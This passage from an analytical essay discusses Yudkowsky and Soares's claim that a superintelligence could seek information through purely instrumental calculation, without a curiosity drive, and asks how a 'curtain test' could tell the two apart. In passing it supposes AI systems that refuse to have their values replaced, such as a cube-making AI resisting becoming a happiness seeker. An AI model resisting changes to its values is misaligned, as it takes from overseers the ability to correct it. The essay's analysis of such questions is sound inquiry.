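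Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind without curiosity could still look for information whose value it can't calculate in advance. They are answering the objection that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they have no inkling of, so someone curious about an odd patch of dirt may dig up treasure that no calculation would have led them to. They reply that people have the urge to dig only because digging in such places has sometimes been useful. A mind without the urge could study the same record, form the general concept of information that turns out to be useful for unobvious reasons, and adopt a policy, such as always investigating strange noises but investigating odd patches of ground only when that takes little effort. It would see no point in adding an emotion to the policy, just as a chess grandmaster would see no point in trying to grow fond of pawns in order to protect them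 better.

This is a convincing argument that curiosity is unnecessary, and it agrees with the framework of Lidayan and colleagues, in which the best possible learner explores only when it expects to gain by it and may never learn everything about the world. But such calculations are rarely feasible in full, so curiosity bonuses are still useful to designers.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would most likely do this work through purely instrumental calculation. They do not claim that every AI will calculate coldly, and they allow that language models may get "some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values", as humans did. An AI that earned reward early on for exploring at random might also develop drives of its own, though probably unlike human curiosity. The key-collecting agent is a small example of how a means could become mixed into what a system pursues.

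Their case is weaker where they suggest that even an AI that starts out with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient. They also argue that an AI devoted to making titanium cubes would refuse to become a seeker of happiness, because that future would contain fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would count the loss of discovery against the replacement. They separate a drive from the machinery that endorses it, so the two claims are consistent if the AI has the curiosity drive without endorsing it. Whether a trained system would have such an unendorsed drive is an empirical question. A purchase at the curtain would not answer it, because an AI could make the same payment whether or not it endorsed the drive.

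The argument makes the curtain test harder to interpret, because a mind of the kind they describe is a very good hedging planner. It would refuse to pay for a card it knew to be useless, but so would any curious agent that valued the answer at less than the price. It would seek out useful information energetically, so energetic research by an AI system is no evidence that the system enjoys or values finding things out. It might well pay a small price for an apparently useless card, because odd facts sometimes prove useful. The strongest evidence that an agent is not such a mind would be a substantial payment, in something it demonstrably wants, for a fact it firmly believes will never be of use. Even then, the agent would have to keep paying after it had time to notice the loss, because a calculating mind could also make such a payment by mistake.
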